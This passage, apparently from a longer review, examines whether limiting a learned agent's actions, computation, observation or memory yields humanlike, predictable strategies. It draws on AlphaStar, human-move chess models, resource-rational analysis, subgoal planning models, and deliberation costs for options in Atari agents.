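# Whether limiting an agent's actions, computation or observation makes its strategies more humanlike and predictable

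## What is limited, and what counts as humanlike or predictable

A learned agent is a computer program that works out how to act from experience or examples, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Designers sometimes limit how fast such an agent may act, how much it may compute, or how much it may observe or remember. Often they only want a fair contest with people. Some researchers also hope that, because people think and move under tight limits, an agent under similar limits might arrive at similar strategies, ones that a person can recognize and anticipate.

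In the war game StarCraft II, two players command hundreds of units in real time by mouse and keyboard, and a program can issue orders far faster than a person can. DeepMind limited its agent, AlphaStar, to 22 actions in any five seconds and a camera that shows only part of the map. AlphaStar still outranked 99.8% of active players. In DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), one professional player says the agent has the speed of the best human players but a style "entirely its own". This is only one player's impression, but it suggests that an agent limited to human speed can still play unlike a human.

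An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses actions from what it observes. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training program adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues gave AlphaStar a reward of +1 for a win, however it won, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In self-play, the agent trains against copies of itself, without human examples. Imitation learning adjusts the policy to reproduce recorded human actions. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games, then trained against versions of itself.

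### Kinds of limit

A limit can restrict action, meaning how often the agent may act and how soon it may respond to an event. It can restrict computation, as when a chess engine may look only a few moves ahead, or observation, as AlphaStar's camera did. It can also restrict memory. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a chess model trained to predict human moves from the current board and the seven before it. Giving the model 31 earlier boards instead brought no significant gain.

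These categories roughly match the biological constraints that Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025) list for game characters in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*: imperfect sight and hearing, forgetting, trouble doing several things at once, and slow reactions. They warn that designers must work out suitable limits for each game, and that the result may just be a less effective agent.

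What counts as human clicking speed depends partly on which actions are counted. StarCraft's counter may register up to three actions for each one that DeepMind counts for AlphaStar, so 22 actions in five seconds is 264 a minute on DeepMind's count and as many as 792 on the game's. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* adds that raw counts leave out mouse accuracy, camera control and the difference between combat clicks and idle ones.

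Limits also differ in form. A cap sets a fixed maximum. AlphaStar, for example, could take up to 22 actions in a five-second window without penalty, but no more. A penalty instead reduces the agent's reward for each unit used. If every action reduced the reward by 0.001, an agent playing for +1 or −1 would do best to skip any click that raised its expected result by less than that. A cap gives the agent little reason to economize until it nears the maximum, whereas a penalty applies to every action but still lets the agent take many actions in an emergency.

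Actions are easy to penalize because they are easy to count. Observation needs a less obvious unit, usually mutual information, which is the number of bits by which knowing what the agent observed reduces uncertainty about what it does. Suppose a driving agent meets a traffic light that is red or green with equal probability. If the agent always stops on red and always goes on green, the mutual information between light and action is one bit. If it always stops, the mutual information is zero, because the light makes no difference. If it does the right thing nine times in ten on either color, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. An information penalty applies to these bits, so the agent is penalized for reacting to the light, not for having it in view.

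Limits also differ in when they apply. An agent that trains under a limit can learn strategies that suit it, whereas a limit added to a finished agent constrains a policy that was learned without it. Chess sites add this second kind of limit when they cut an engine's search depth so that amateurs can compete, a practice known as attenuation. AlphaStar also had a delay of about 110 milliseconds between observing and acting that was present in live matches but absent in training.

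### Four outcomes that come apart

Behavior is hierarchical when the agent chooses whole multi-step courses of action, called options, and follows each until it ends. For example, an agent might decide once to walk to the door instead of deciding on each step. Behavior is interpretable when a person can explain it in terms of goals, subgoals or reasons. It is predictable when a stated observer, such as a person or a trained model, can forecast it. It is humanlike when it is close to human behavior on a stated measure, such as moves, timing or errors.

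Limited observation, predictability, humanlike behavior and interpretability are separate properties, and an agent can have some without the others. An agent that always presses the same key is perfectly predictable but not humanlike. It uses zero bits of observation, so a strong enough penalty on using information could well produce it. An agent that ignores its surroundings and chooses each action by flipping a coin also uses zero bits, but its actions can't be predicted. A hierarchical agent isn't necessarily interpretable either, since it may group its actions into chunks that people have no name for.

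Conversely, a human expert is humanlike by definition but hard to predict. *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, uses the example of the chess champion Garry Kasparov. A weaker player cannot predict Kasparov's moves but can predict with some confidence that he will win, because the player knows his goal and his skill. Calling an agent "predictable" therefore means little without specifying what is being predicted, since an agent's results may be predictable when its individual steps are not, or the other way round.

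How easily an observer can interpret an agent's behavior also depends on what the observer already believes. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three properties that are easy to confuse. Legible behavior reveals the agent's goal, explicable behavior fits what the observer expected, and predictable behavior lets the observer foresee the rest from the beginning. In the paper's example, an office robot takes a path from which it can no longer reach the mail. An observer who thinks the robot fetches either mail or coffee can infer that it is going for coffee, but one who thinks it might also be emptying the trash can't tell which of the two it is doing.

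"Humanlike" is hard to define because people differ. Świechowski and Ślęzak cite definitions such as being indistinguishable from human players, and point out that a child, a retiree and a professional play the same game differently. Lin (2025), in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, traces human-likeness to three foundations: biological constraints, psychology and economics, and social and cultural consensus. Limits on speed, sight and computation address the first and some of the second, but it is hard to see how they would address the third.

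Two of the four, seeming human and being predictable, may even conflict. Świechowski and Ślęzak report earlier work that found a strong correlation between unpredictability and seeming human, and players tend to spot bots by their repetition. A designer may therefore have to choose between an agent that people accept as human and one whose behavior they can predict.

### Measuring them

The direct way to measure predictability is to show an observer a situation, collect a forecast, and compare it with what the agent does. Asking people whether they find a system predictable is a poor substitute. In *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026), 200 people worked with a program that classifies the sentiment of text. Explanations changed how predictable people felt the program was but did not improve their forecasts. Added randomness made their forecasts worse but did not change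 how predictable they felt the program was.

The observer can also be a machine. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the general arrangement, in which a second system forecasts whether the first one's output will be valid. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) makes a coarser prediction, estimating the success rates of 100 models without running them. As in the Kasparov example, this predicts results rather than individual steps.

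Performing about as well as people do is not enough to make an agent humanlike, as McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) explain in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. Two students who each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly may have as few as 40 correct answers in common. Similarly, a weakened chess engine can win and lose as often as a beginner while making mistakes that no beginner makes. A limit can therefore easily bring an agent's overall strength to a human level without making its individual decisions match people's.

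Move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a model picks the move the human played, measures the second. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted online games by player rating and tested on roughly 500,000 positions per rating band. Their model, Maia, peaked at about 53%. Its successor Maia-3, from Monroe and colleagues, reaches 57.1% on a different test set, and *Matilda* (2026) calls it the most accurate current predictor of human moves. These models describe a typical player of a given rating. Tuning one to a particular person adds four or five percentage points, according to *Matilda*, and takes at least 5,000 of that person's games.

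The best available forecaster of human chess still mispredicts more than four moves in ten. Anyone who argues that an agent will be predictable because it is humanlike has to account for that error rate. The standard test also excludes moves made with under 30 seconds left on the clock because they are considered noisy. That is reasonable for training a chess tutor, but it removes the moves where human limits constrain players most.

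Accuracy measures can also score an agent that plays exactly as people do no higher than one that doesn't, or even lower. Suppose that in some position 60% of players take a pawn and 40% retreat. Agent A always takes, while agent B takes 60% of the time and retreats 40%, as people do. *UniMaia* (2026) uses two versions of the accuracy measure. Top-move accuracy is based only on the agent's most likely move, so A and B both score 60%. Expected accuracy is the average probability that the agent gave to the human's move, so A scores 60% and B scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%.

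A statistical distance between the two populations captures the difference. The most common one in this field is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. It averages the logarithm of how many times likelier each move is among people than for the agent, weighting each move by how often people play it. An agent that takes the pawn 90% of the time and retreats 10% has a divergence of about 0.45 bits from the human mix above. Agent B's divergence is zero, and Agent A's is infinite because it never makes a move that people often make. The order of comparison matters, since swapping people and the agent in the calculation gives 0.33 bits for the 90–10 agent.

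KL divergence can be used to train an agent as well as to measure its behavior. Vinyals and colleagues penalized AlphaStar during reinforcement learning for diverging from the policy it had learned from human games. Penalizing an agent for the information it uses also penalizes KL divergence. Mutual information is the average KL divergence between what an agent does after a particular observation and what it does overall, so the penalty applies to each departure from a default policy, which is how the agent acts when it uses no information about the particular situation.

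Researchers compare whole trajectories when there are no discrete moves to match. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated robot hand. One of its measures, dynamic time warping, stretches or compresses two recordings until they line up as well as possible, then adds up the remaining gaps. The paper scales this measure so that 1 means as close to the human recordings as those are to each other, and 0 means no closer than random motion. An agent trained on reward alone opened a door in 43% of attempts but scored −0.39, which is further from the human recordings than random motion. A high score doesn't show that an agent can do the task either, since one agent that drew on human recordings scored 0.64 in a hammering task and never succeeded.

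Researchers also commonly use human judges. Guo and colleagues showed 19 people pairs of videos, one of a human operator and one of an agent, and asked which was the human. Judges would pick a perfect imitation half the time. They picked the best agent 39% of the time, and almost never picked the door-opening agent just described when it performed that task. In *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization*, Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues (2026) raised the best figure to 43% with 22 judges. The panels are small, and judges respond less to strategy than to what they can see in a short clip, such as an odd bend of the wrist.

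A trained model can serve as the judge. Świechowski and Ślęzak trained a neural network on game logs from a tactical shooter to tell people from bots. It reached an F1 score of 0.92, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. An earlier model, which used 20 summary features per match, scored 0.58. The weaker model was much worse at telling the same bots from people, so the strength of a claim that an agent passes for human depends on how good the detector was.

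### Three positions

One camp starts from resource rationality, the view that human thinking makes near-best use of limited time, memory and computation, and concludes that an agent with the same limits and the same task should arrive at similar strategies. A second camp argues that penalizing an agent for using information or making decisions yields simple behavior that an observer can forecast, whether or not it is humanlike. Sceptics expect a weaker agent that is no more humanlike, or one that finds a shortcut, a strategy that earns reward in training but does not do what the designer intended. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg write that people imagine weakening a system makes it more humanlike, but "there is no particular reason why this needs to be the case".

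Experiments could test much of this. An agent slowed to human speed might change its strategy, or it might keep the same strategy and click less. An agent that observes or communicates less might become easier to understand, or it might only give an observer less information. When a limited agent does look human, the cause could be the limit or the human recordings in its training. AlphaStar had both, so its results alone can't separate the two effects. It is also unclear how far findings about game-playing agents apply to language models, where limiting thinking usually means limiting how much text the model may write before it answers.

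## The case that human limits produce human strategies

Someone planning a trip across town heads for a place they know, such as the station, and works out the rest from there instead of comparing every possible route. The route may be longer than necessary, but planning it takes seconds. On the resource-rational view, people's habits, rules of thumb and subgoals are good solutions given people's limits, and a machine with the same limits should find them too, even if nobody shows it how people behave.

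The argument is that people make sensible use of limited minds, and that a machine under the same limits comes to act like a person. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, at least from simple tasks. There is much less evidence for the second.

### From Simon to bounded optimality

In the classical theory of rational choice, a decision-maker picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by probability. The theory assumes that thinking takes no time or effort. In the 1950s Herbert Simon objected that a sensible strategy has to suit the mind's limits as well as the environment. He proposed that people often satisfice, meaning they take the first option that is good enough. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020), a survey of the field, gives the example of a person who wants to win at least $5 and can choose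 among seven gambles. If every payoff in the second gamble is above $5, the person can take it without looking at the remaining five.

Satisficing leaves open how good is good enough. Computer scientists later offered a more exact standard called bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal for a particular machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. This standard applies to the program, not to each action. Suppose a chess computer has one second per move. Finding the best move in some positions might take it an hour, so even the program that gets the best results on that computer within that time limit will sometimes play a worse move.

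Lieder and Griffiths apply the same idea to people. The best heuristic h for a given brain is the one that maximizes

E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)]

among all the heuristics that the brain can run. The first term is the expected utility of the outcome. The second is the expected cost of thinking, which depends on the time t that the heuristic takes, the mental resources ρ that it ties up, and λ, the value of those resources for other purposes. Suppose an hour spent comparing phone contracts saves someone $10 more than taking the first decent offer would. If the hour is worth $15 to them, taking the first decent offer is the better heuristic. Nobody has to solve this equation in their head, since Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, childhood development and learning have already done most of the work.

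In resource-rational models, the agent still looks for the best policy that its limits allow, as *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) points out. A satisficing learner can instead aim for a policy that it knows to be worse, because that policy takes less information to learn.

The approach can explain some behavior that looks foolish. Suppose one of two buttons pays out on each turn, and 70% of the time it is the left one. Always pressing left wins 70% of the time, but people tend to press left on about 70% of turns, which wins only 58% of the time. A person would behave like this if they imagined a single outcome before each press and acted on it. According to work that Lieder and Griffiths review, imagining just one outcome is the best policy when acting takes up to three times as long as imagining, because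 a person who deliberates less gets more turns. Larger stakes justify more thought, and people do move toward always choosing the better option as the money at stake rises.

Lieder and Griffiths cite a finding that people adjust their mix of planning and habit to the time they have, as one would expect if habits save computation.

Perhaps the most persuasive result in the survey is a strategy that researchers found by calculation before they saw anyone use it. They studied a task in which people choose among bets and click to uncover the payoffs. An automatic search for the best strategy produced one that psychologists had not described, in which a person looks only at each bet's payoff for the most likely outcome and takes the first bet whose payoff is high enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used this strategy for the kinds of problem where it is best.

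Other results fit this account less well. In one set of planning tasks, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent, but their planning steps agreed with the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. The optimal strategy therefore predicted people's overall success much better than their next step. In simple perceptual tasks, people also collect more evidence before deciding than the optimal model does.

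### Three human limits

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) extends the argument to machines. People have limited time to learn and a single brain with a fixed amount of computation, and they cannot copy what they know directly into another person's brain. Machines need not share any of these limits. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, trained on several human lifetimes of simulated play.

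Griffiths attributes subgoals to limited computation. An agent with enough computation doesn't need them because it can plan all the way to the final goal. This may be why Go experts found some AI play alien. They couldn't identify a goal behind certain moves, and there may have been none beyond a small expected advantage many moves later.

The Rubik's cube shows the same contrast. A computer can solve any scrambled cube in at most 20 moves, but the shortest solutions have little structure, and storing them takes a huge lookup table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves. They memorize a few dozen to a few hundred move sequences and work through subgoals, such as completing one side. The method fits in a short booklet, so a person can learn and explain it.

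A designer who wants an agent to solve a Rubik's Cube in a humanlike way needs a limit that favors the method people learn from a booklet over a lookup table of solutions. A cap on memory might well do that. A cap on moves per second wouldn't, since an agent can look up answers slowly. A cap of 20 moves per cube would rule out the human method but still allow the table. The case for limits therefore depends on choosing a limit that made human strategies worthwhile for people.

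### Why a limited planner uses subgoals

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, turned the idea about subgoals into a model with three nested levels. For someone walking from work to the post office by way of a familiar café, the lowest level is a planning algorithm that finds the individual steps to the café. The level above chooses the sequence of subgoals, here the café and then the post office. The top level selects which places in town should serve as subgoals, given all the trips a person might have to make.

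The model scores each leg of a trip, from a starting place s to a subgoal z, as

R(s, z) = E[R(π) − t]

Here π is the plan that the algorithm finds, R(π) is the reward for carrying it out, and t is the algorithm's run-time. The reward is minus the length of the plan, because the aim is to arrive in few steps. The score for a trip is the sum of the scores for its legs, using the best available sequence of subgoals. The value of a set of subgoals is the average score over all trips, so a good set keeps both the plans and the time spent finding them short.

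On a large open grid, planning to a midpoint first reduces the amount of search. Suppose the goal is ten squares away in a straight line and the planner uses breadth-first search, which examines every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on. There are 2d² + 2d + 1 squares within d steps, so one search to distance 10 covers about 221 squares, while two searches to distance 5 cover about 61 each, or 122 in total. The route is ten steps long either way, so using the midpoint improves the score from −231 to −132.

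A subgoal can help even if it isn't on the shortest route. If the café is one square to the side of the midpoint, the route grows to 12 steps and the two searches cover 170 squares, for a score of −182, which is still better than planning the whole trip at once. Like people, such a planner will take a slightly longer route because it is easier to work out. Subgoals reduce searching far more when every step opens up new possibilities. With three new options at each step, there are 59,049 possible positions ten steps ahead but only 243 five steps ahead.

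Whether subgoals save computation depends on how the planner searches. Correa and colleagues also tested a random walk, which moves to a random neighboring square until it reaches its target. A subgoal never speeds this up, because the walker has to find the subgoal first, even when it might otherwise have stumbled on the goal. The expected time is longer unless every route to the goal passes through the subgoal. Limited computation produces hierarchy in planners that search systematically, because the amount of search they need grows faster than the distance, but it isn't enough on its own. Many learned policies choose an action directly from an observation, without searching ahead. They have no search to shorten, so this argument gives no reason to expect subgoals from them.

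The best subgoals can also depend on the search algorithm. An earlier paper, *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020), applied the model to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between pegs. For breadth-first search, the best three subgoals were one bottleneck position and two of its neighbors. For a search guided by a rough estimate of the distance to the goal, they were three bottlenecks equally far apart. Two agents with equally tight limits might therefore break the same task into different parts.

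### Testing the subgoals on people

Earlier studies had mostly used a few hand-picked maps with an obvious bottleneck, where rival theories tend to agree. In the 2022 paper, Correa and colleagues compared the theories on all 11,117 ways of connecting eight locations into a single map. They then tested people on 30 of these maps, chosen at random from those with enough long trips. The analysis covers 806 people and excludes those whose routes were too inefficient.

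Each person learned one map by making 60 trips on it. The researchers arranged the locations in a circle in random order, so distances on the screen did not show how closely places were connected. During a trip, people saw only the connections from their current location. The researchers then asked people to name a place they would visit on the way from A to B, to say which place they would set as a subgoal, and to pick a location for instant teleportation.

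Among the theories that derive subgoals from some idea of optimality, one version of the run-time model fit best on all three questions. It searches to a small depth, starts again with a slightly larger one, and repeats until it reaches the goal. It fit better than a theory in which people compress descriptions of good routes and another in which they infer how the map divides into regions. The random-walk version fit worst.

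A simpler rule fitted even better. People tended to choose locations with high betweenness centrality, which measures how often a location lies on the shortest routes between other locations. Its predictions are close to those of the best run-time model, so Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like it as a shortcut for keeping planning computation low. That is plausible, but the rule doesn't take into account how much computation planning takes, and people who simply notice busy junctions could give the same answers. Correa and colleagues also doubt that people calculate betweenness centrality literally, since this would mean finding the best route between every pair of locations.

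The experiment shows more about which subgoals people choose than about why they have subgoals at all. A message during the trips told people that setting subgoals might be helpful, and the study didn't vary how much planning people could do. People's stated subgoals were only loosely related to their earlier routes. When several routes were equally short, people had taken one through the subgoal they later named 75.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% if they had chosen among those routes at random. The two measurements were minutes apart, which probably weakened the link.

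### Agents with a limited description length

*Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) comes closer to testing the claim about machines. Binz and Schulz imposed a limit on artificial agents, trained them without data on human choices, and compared their behavior with people's.

Their agents learn how to learn, which is called meta-learning. A training program gives a neural network many short gambling problems, each with new payoffs, and adjusts the network's weights so that it earns more over a whole problem. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the network can adapt to a new problem only through its internal memory of what it has tried and what it earned. The weights therefore amount to a strategy for learning.

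Binz and Schulz cap the complexity of that strategy. Training maximizes the expected total reward subject to

KL[q(W|Λ) ‖ p(W)] ≤ C

W stands for the network's weights. The distribution p(W) is a starting assumption about them, and q(W|Λ) is the distribution that training produces by adjusting the parameters Λ. The KL divergence between the two is the description length, roughly the amount of information needed to specify the weights to someone who already knows the starting assumption. With a small C, the network can hold only a simple strategy. Binz and Schulz measure description length in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

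The first data came from 44 people who had each played 20 games with two slot machines, making ten choices per game. A player has to balance exploiting the machine that looks better against exploring the other. Agents with up to 100 nats mostly chose the machine with the higher estimated payoff, but with a lot of noise. Above 100 nats, they behaved increasingly as if they were using Thompson sampling. This strategy draws a plausible payoff for each machine from the player's current beliefs and picks the machine with the higher draw, so choices vary more when the player is unsure. Above about 1,000 nats, the agents also gave a small bonus to the machine they knew less about. People combine random exploration with this directed kind.

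The limited agents described 32 of the 44 people better than any standard exploration strategy did. Their total misfit score, where lower is better, was 5,563, against 6,159 for a formula that mixes the standard strategies. Over 8,800 choices, the agents' score corresponds to a probability of roughly 0.73 for each choice a person actually made, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip. So the agents resemble people more than the alternatives do, but individual choices are still hard to predict.

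Binz and Schulz then compared agents under tighter limits with people whose decision-making is impaired. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player makes 100 choices among four options. Two options pay 100 points every time but carry occasional penalties that average 125 points per choice, for a net loss of 25. The other two pay 50 points with penalties that average 25, for a net gain of 25. Healthy people learn to favor the second pair, while people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, keep choosing the first. Agents with a long description length behaved like the healthy group, and agents with a short one behaved like the patients. This is probably because the steady payoff is easier to learn than the irregular penalties, so an agent limited to a very simple strategy learns only the payoff.

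The third comparison was with how exploration changes as people grow up. In a study of 147 people aged 12 to 28, older participants were better at saving directed exploration for games with many choices left, where the information would be more useful. Random exploration showed no such change with age. Increasing the agents' description length reproduced both patterns, although the effect on directed exploration was only about half as large as in people. Training the agents on noisier games reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. People also made more random choices than the agents.

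This is good evidence that a limit can produce humanlike behavior without human examples. But one setting of the limit produces behavior like a healthy adult's, another like a younger teenager's and a third like that of a patient with brain damage. A designer would have to find the right setting, and may need human data to do so. The tasks are also very simple, with at most four options and no need to plan a route or anticipate an opponent.

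### Policy complexity and reaction time

Description length measures how complicated a strategy is to store. Policy complexity is the mutual information between an agent's situation and its actions. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, penalize policy complexity and use the same quantity to predict how long each decision should take:

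RT(s) = RT₀ + m × KL[π(·|s) ‖ π(·)]

RT₀ is the time needed to move, and m converts information into time. The KL divergence measures how far the agent departs from its default policy, π(·), in situation s. Suppose an agent on a grid goes up, down, left and right equally often by default. In a spot where it must always go right, the divergence is 2 bits. If it already goes right 70% of the time by default, the divergence is about 0.51 bits. Responses should therefore be slower the further they depart from habit.

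William Hick reported in 1952 that people's reaction time rose roughly in proportion to the information needed to choose a response. Wu and Sims extend this finding from a fixed set of responses to a series of decisions.

Agents were trained to cross a frozen lake with holes in it and to walk along a cliff. A stronger penalty led to simpler policies, shorter predicted reaction times and less reward. The predicted times stayed long near the holes and on the narrow path above the cliff, where a mistake had serious consequences. People seem to behave similarly, walking across a field without thinking but slowing down near an edge.

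Wu and Sims also moved agents through a series of 20 related maps. Agents with a stronger penalty lost less reward when the map changed, but ended up with less reward on each map. Some of this apparent robustness came from slow learning, because these agents hadn't yet learned much that they could lose. Agents with very simple policies also varied more in performance between training runs, so a simpler policy didn't make the results of training easier to predict.

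The model hasn't yet been tested against human data. Wu and Sims set the movement time to 0.001 and m to 1 arbitrarily, rather than fitting them to human data. Their results show that one penalty can link simple behavior with fast responses, which makes the theory easier to test, but the results can't show that the predicted times match people's.

### Can a suitable limit explain anything?

A critic could object that no behavior can disprove the claim that people make the best use of limited minds. A researcher can make any behavior, however odd, count as optimal by assuming that every alternative takes far more mental effort. Unless something restricts how much effort a researcher may assume, the claim has no content.

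Bates, Sims and Jacobs make a version of this objection in a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths' survey. They complain that the limit changes with the subject: time in models of decisions, storage in models of memory, the number of variables in models of reasoning, and effort in models of language. They warn that this could lead to "just-so" theorizing, and propose using one limit throughout, a cap on the information a mind can carry from input to output. Wu and Sims's paper, which shares an author with the commentary, takes the same approach. In another commentary, Atmanspacher and colleagues doubt that people's problems have the exact probabilities that such models need. Someone deciding whom to marry, for instance, can't list the possible outcomes and their probabilities.

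Using a single kind of limit helps make an agent predictable, but the strength of the limit still matters a lot. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) simulated an agent choosing among three slot machines, with a penalty on the information that passed from its beliefs to its actions. With a low penalty, the agent explored by Thompson sampling. With a moderate penalty, it always chose the machine with the highest expected payoff, and with a high penalty, it chose almost at random. The agent would therefore be easy to predict under a moderate penalty and hard to predict under a low or high one.

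The agent probably chose at random because its training stopped before it reached the best policy, not because random choice is optimal under the penalty. Always choosing the best machine uses zero bits, so it incurs no penalty, and it earns more than choosing at random. But the algorithm starts from equal probabilities and improves them over a fixed number of rounds, and a high penalty makes each improvement tiny. If training did stop too early, someone who saw only the behavior could easily mistake an effect of incomplete training for an effect of the limit on the agent.

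Lieder and Griffiths accept much of the criticism. The last step of their method is to revise the assumed limits and try again when a model's predictions fail, which they call a "double-edged sword". To constrain these revisions, they recommend measuring people's limits independently, for example with tests of memory or processing speed. Where that is impossible, they want researchers to judge a model by how well it predicts behavior it wasn't built to explain. They admit that uncertainty about the true limits can make these models hard to refute in practice.

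The studies above meet this standard to differing degrees. Correa and colleagues preregistered their main comparison between the depth-limited search model and one of its rivals, so they didn't pick the winning algorithm after seeing the answers. But in their 2020 paper, the model failed to match people's choices on one map. People overwhelmingly placed a "bus stop" at the bottleneck, although no subgoal had any benefit under the model. Correa and colleagues suggested that choosing a bus stop might involve a different process from planning. They may be right, but a theory with many such exceptions would be hard to test.

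In *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, a forerunner of the description-length study, Binz and Endres (2019) let the limit vary from person to person. Of the same 44 people, nine were best fitted by one setting, nine by another, 20 by a third and six by a fourth. This freedom could inflate the theory's fit, so Binz and Endres averaged its performance over all the settings instead of taking the best one for each person. The limited agents still explained the group's choices better than either of two standard exploration strategies alone. One setting in the middle of the range was nobody's best fit, which is hard to explain if people simply differ in how much capacity they have.

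In their reply to the commentaries, Lieder and Griffiths describe resource-rational analysis as a methodological advance for studying how people think, why they differ and how they could think better. That is a reasonable defense of the approach within psychology, because a method can be useful even if people often fall short of the optimum. It gives less support to the claim about machines, which requires that people's strategies actually be close to optimal.

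A psychologist can choose a limit after seeing the behavior it is meant to explain, but a designer has to set an agent's limit before training starts. This makes the claim about machines easier to refute. It also requires the designer to know which limit to impose and how tight to make it, and the theory doesn't yet specify either for most tasks.

### From explaining people to building machines

Even a model that fits people perfectly wouldn't show that imposing its limit on a machine makes the machine humanlike. Besides the limit, the model includes a goal, a set of tasks and a list of basic mental operations. Lieder and Griffiths, for example, suppose that a mind can count and recall memories but can't directly apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities. A neural network has different basic operations, so a step that is quick for a person may be slow for the network, and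 vice versa. The best strategy under the same time limit could therefore differ between them.

The tasks an agent is trained on also matter. Binz and Schulz trained their agents on the same kinds of gambling problems people faced in the experiments, and changing the amount of noise in those problems changed how closely the agents resembled people. People also bring expectations from the rest of their lives, which a designer can't easily copy.

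Knowing which strategy is optimal may also reveal little about which one an agent will learn. Lieder and Griffiths note that when many different mechanisms perform almost equally well, evolution and learning need not arrive at the best one. A training program need not find it either. If a humanlike strategy earns 98 points and a strange one earns 99, training under a humanlike limit gives no reason to expect the humanlike one.

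People also learn some of their strategies from others. Griffiths traces teaching, language and accumulated culture to the fact that people can't copy knowledge from brain to brain. Go players draw on what earlier generations wrote about the game, and few people who can solve a Rubik's cube invented their method. An agent that learns only by self-play inherits none of this knowledge. Even if it were limited to a human's memory and speed, it would have to discover everything alone, and it might well settle on strategies that no human community ever adopted.

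Griffiths therefore expects humanlike intelligence only from machines that face limits on time, computation and communication together, and he thinks most machines don't. He offers a space probe as a possible exception, since it has to draw conclusions and act on its own with little power and a slow, low-bandwidth link to Earth.

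## The case that charging for information and decisions produces simple, predictable behavior

An agent such as a delivery robot or a self-driving car may not need to resemble a person, as long as people nearby can tell what it will do next. Some researchers try to make an agent predictable by reducing its reward whenever it makes a new decision or uses information about its surroundings. They expect the agent to give up decisions and information that aren't worth the penalty, which should make its behavior simpler and more regular. This argument doesn't assume that people's strategies are optimal or that the agent has the same limits as people.

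### A penalty for each new decision

An option consists of an initiation set, which specifies the situations in which the agent may start the option, a policy for choosing individual actions, and a termination function, which gives the probability that the option ends in each situation. With an option for leaving a room, the agent might start anywhere in the room, head for the door and end the option in the corridor, where a higher-level policy selects the next one.

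In principle, an agent doesn't need options, because it can earn the maximum reward by choosing every action separately. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, justify options with Simon's idea that decision-makers have limited resources for thinking. They subtract a deliberation cost, η, from the reward each time the agent ends an option and chooses again, but subtract nothing while it follows an option.

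Longer options spread this cost over more steps. Suppose an option continues after each step with probability κ, and the agent values a reward one step later at γ times its present value. The option's discounted duration d and its cost per step are

d = 1 / (1 − γκ)

cost per step = η / d = (1 − γκ)η

With κ = 0.9, an option lasts ten steps on average. With γ = 0.99, later steps count slightly less, so those ten steps are equivalent to about 9.2, and the penalty is about 0.11η per step. An agent that chooses afresh at every step has κ = 0 and incurs the full η each time.

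The deliberation cost also affects when an option ends. Suppose continuing is worth 5.00 points and choosing again is worth 5.01. Without a deliberation cost, training makes the agent more likely to end the option. With a deliberation cost of 0.02, the extra 0.01 is too small to justify choosing again, so the agent learns to continue, accepting a slightly worse course of action to avoid a decision. This doesn't save much real computation, though, because the agent's neural network still processes the screen at every step to check whether the option should end.

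Harb and colleagues tested a deliberation cost on four Atari games. Without the cost, the agents soon ended every option after a single step, but with it, options lasted longer and scores often improved. Some versions counted only the immediate cost of a switch during training, while others also counted the cost of later switches.

| Version | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
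| No deliberation cost | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| η = 0.02, immediate cost only | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| η = 0.03, immediate cost only | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |
| η = 0.02, later costs too | 285 | 6,800 | 383 | 13,970 |
| η = 0.025, later costs too | 777 | 8,700 | 414 | 13,630 |
| A3C, without options | 284 | 6,723 | 552 | 28,766 |

The gain in Hero is large, but scores vary erratically with η. In the versions that counted later costs, the Hero score was zero at η = 0.005 and 13,835 at η = 0.01. A3C, the algorithm that Harb and colleagues extended with options, beat the most consistent setting (η = 0.02, immediate cost only) in three of the four games. A3C's games started from different positions, so the scores may not be directly comparable.

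Harb and colleagues also report that the cost made the agents more interpretable. Their evidence is a set of pictures from Amidar, a game where the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, with the agent's route colored by option. Without the cost, the agent switched options at every step, but with it, each option covered a long stretch and ended at certain intersections. A person could reasonably describe this as "go to a junction, then decide". But Amidar's grid makes such structure unusually easy to see, and they didn't ask anyone to explain or predict what the agent did.

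### Why options collapse without a penalty

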